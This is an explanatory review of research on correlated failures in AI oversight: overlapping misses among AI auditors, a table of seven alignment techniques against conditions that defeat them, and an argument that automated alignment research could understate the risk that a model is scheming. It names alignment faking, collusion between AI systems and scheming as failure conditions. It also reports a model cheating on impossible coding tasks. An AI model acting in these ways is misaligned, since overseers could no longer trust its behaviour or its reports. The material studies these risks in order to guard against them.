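Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 46% of misses have common causes when auditors come from different vendors, a figure they derive from Kohli's panel of nine AI judges. But Kohli's correlation was raw, with no adjustment for case difficulty, and an auditor with entirely different components might still miss many of the same hard cases. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this and describe their estimate of what separating components can achieve as an upper bound.

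A replication by Taiko Toeda showed that the share of faults missed by every auditor depends heavily on the assumed pattern of misses. If each auditor misses 10% of faults and the pairwise correlation is 0.44, nine auditors would all miss the same 4.64% of faults if they share a fixed blind spot, but only 0.94% if faults vary smoothly in difficulty.

The model also omits false alarms, so an auditor that flagged everything would score perfectly. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose planting faults in test agents and using panels of three or more auditors to measure the common-cause share directly.

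### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Developers could also look for shared weaknesses before building anything. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques, which are meant to make an AI system behave as people intend, against seven conditions that might defeat them. Their ratings are judgements based on the literature, and they call the analysis exploratory.

Three of the techniques train a model on feedback, which comes from people in RLHF, from another AI that follows written principles in RLAIF, and from a supervisor weaker than the model in weak-to-strong training. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person divides tasks among weaker AI systems and trains a stronger one on the combined result. Representation engineering adjusts a model's internal activity. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would offer explanations and predictions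 without pursuing goals.

| Condition | Techniques at risk | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost or loss of performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | Iterated amplification |
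| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Checking work is hardly easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Good behaviour in training generalises dangerously | All except Scientist AI | None |

Iterated amplification counts as unclear in two rows because Dung and Mai list it as free of both problems in their table but write in their text that it may be prone to them.

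The three feedback techniques require the fewest resources to use, but all five conditions that could make RLHF fail could also make the other two fail. Debate and representation engineering share only the last condition. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them, although they note that nobody has shown that debate works in a highly capable general system.

A critic could reply that a condition that threatens several techniques need not make them fail together. Suppose a condition has a 10% chance of arising, that each of three techniques then fails independently with a probability of 30%, and that none fails otherwise. Each technique has a 3% chance of failing, and all three fail together with a probability of 0.1 × 0.3³ = 0.27%. That is a hundred times what independence predicts, but still only about a tenth of the risk with one technique. If the 30% were 90% instead,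 one technique would fail with a probability of 9% and all three with a probability of 7.3%, so adding techniques would reduce the risk only a little. The table would show both cases in the same way.

The ratings therefore show which combinations deserve testing, but they don't measure how much protection any combination gives. They cover only training and design methods. Dung and Mai left out monitoring and safety evaluations, although they consider both promising as additional layers because these work differently from the rated methods.

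### Ten papers that share an assumption

An assessment of a whole AI system combines many pieces of evidence, and the errors in them can also coincide. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute consider a future in which AI agents do most of the research on whether the next generation of AI is safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, they argue that the resulting assessments could be badly overconfident even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone and every individual finding is sound.

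Ten research papers could each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If the papers all rely on one theory of how AI models behave, an error in that theory would undermine all ten.

For example, suppose an assessor initially gives a 50% probability that the model is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming as if it is. Ten independent papers multiply the odds against scheming by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and reduce its probability to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory shared by the papers is wrong, in which case they would have reached the same results whether or not the model was scheming. The probability of scheming is then about 9%. A thousand more papers based on the theory would hardly lower it, just as adding overseers can't reduce the joint miss rate below the size of their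 shared blind spot.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to make the problem worse for several reasons. Agents may share training data and model weights, so their mistakes would be more alike than those of different people. Training on human approval may leave mainly the errors that human reviewers don't notice. Agents could also produce more papers than anyone can check for common assumptions. An assessor could simplify the task by asking an agent to pick out the few most important papers, but would then have to trust the agent's choice.

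This argument concerns research that mostly hasn't happened yet. Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that current models make serious errors, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. This evidence shows that individual outputs can be unreliable, but not that errors coincide more often in AI research than in human research.

The best answer to their argument is that correlation causes overconfidence only when the assessor ignores it. An assessor who knows about the common theory can account for the 10% chance that it is wrong, as in the calculation above, and can commission work that doesn't depend on it. Bowkis and colleagues themselves note that some safety engineers propose handling correlated evidence with Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams that record how pieces of evidence depend on one another. The problem is not new, since human researchers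 also share theories and methods.

This answer works for assumptions that somebody has identified. Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned about unidentified assumptions, and about groups of papers that depend on each other even though no two of them appear to. They also doubt that later experience would correct a mistake in time, because an overconfident assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system.

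Experiments could settle some of the disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing whether AI agents can accurately predict sets of correlated events. They also suggest giving agents finished research projects from after their training data ends, so that the right answers are known. Comparing the agents' errors with those of human teams on the same projects would show whether the agents' errors are more correlated.
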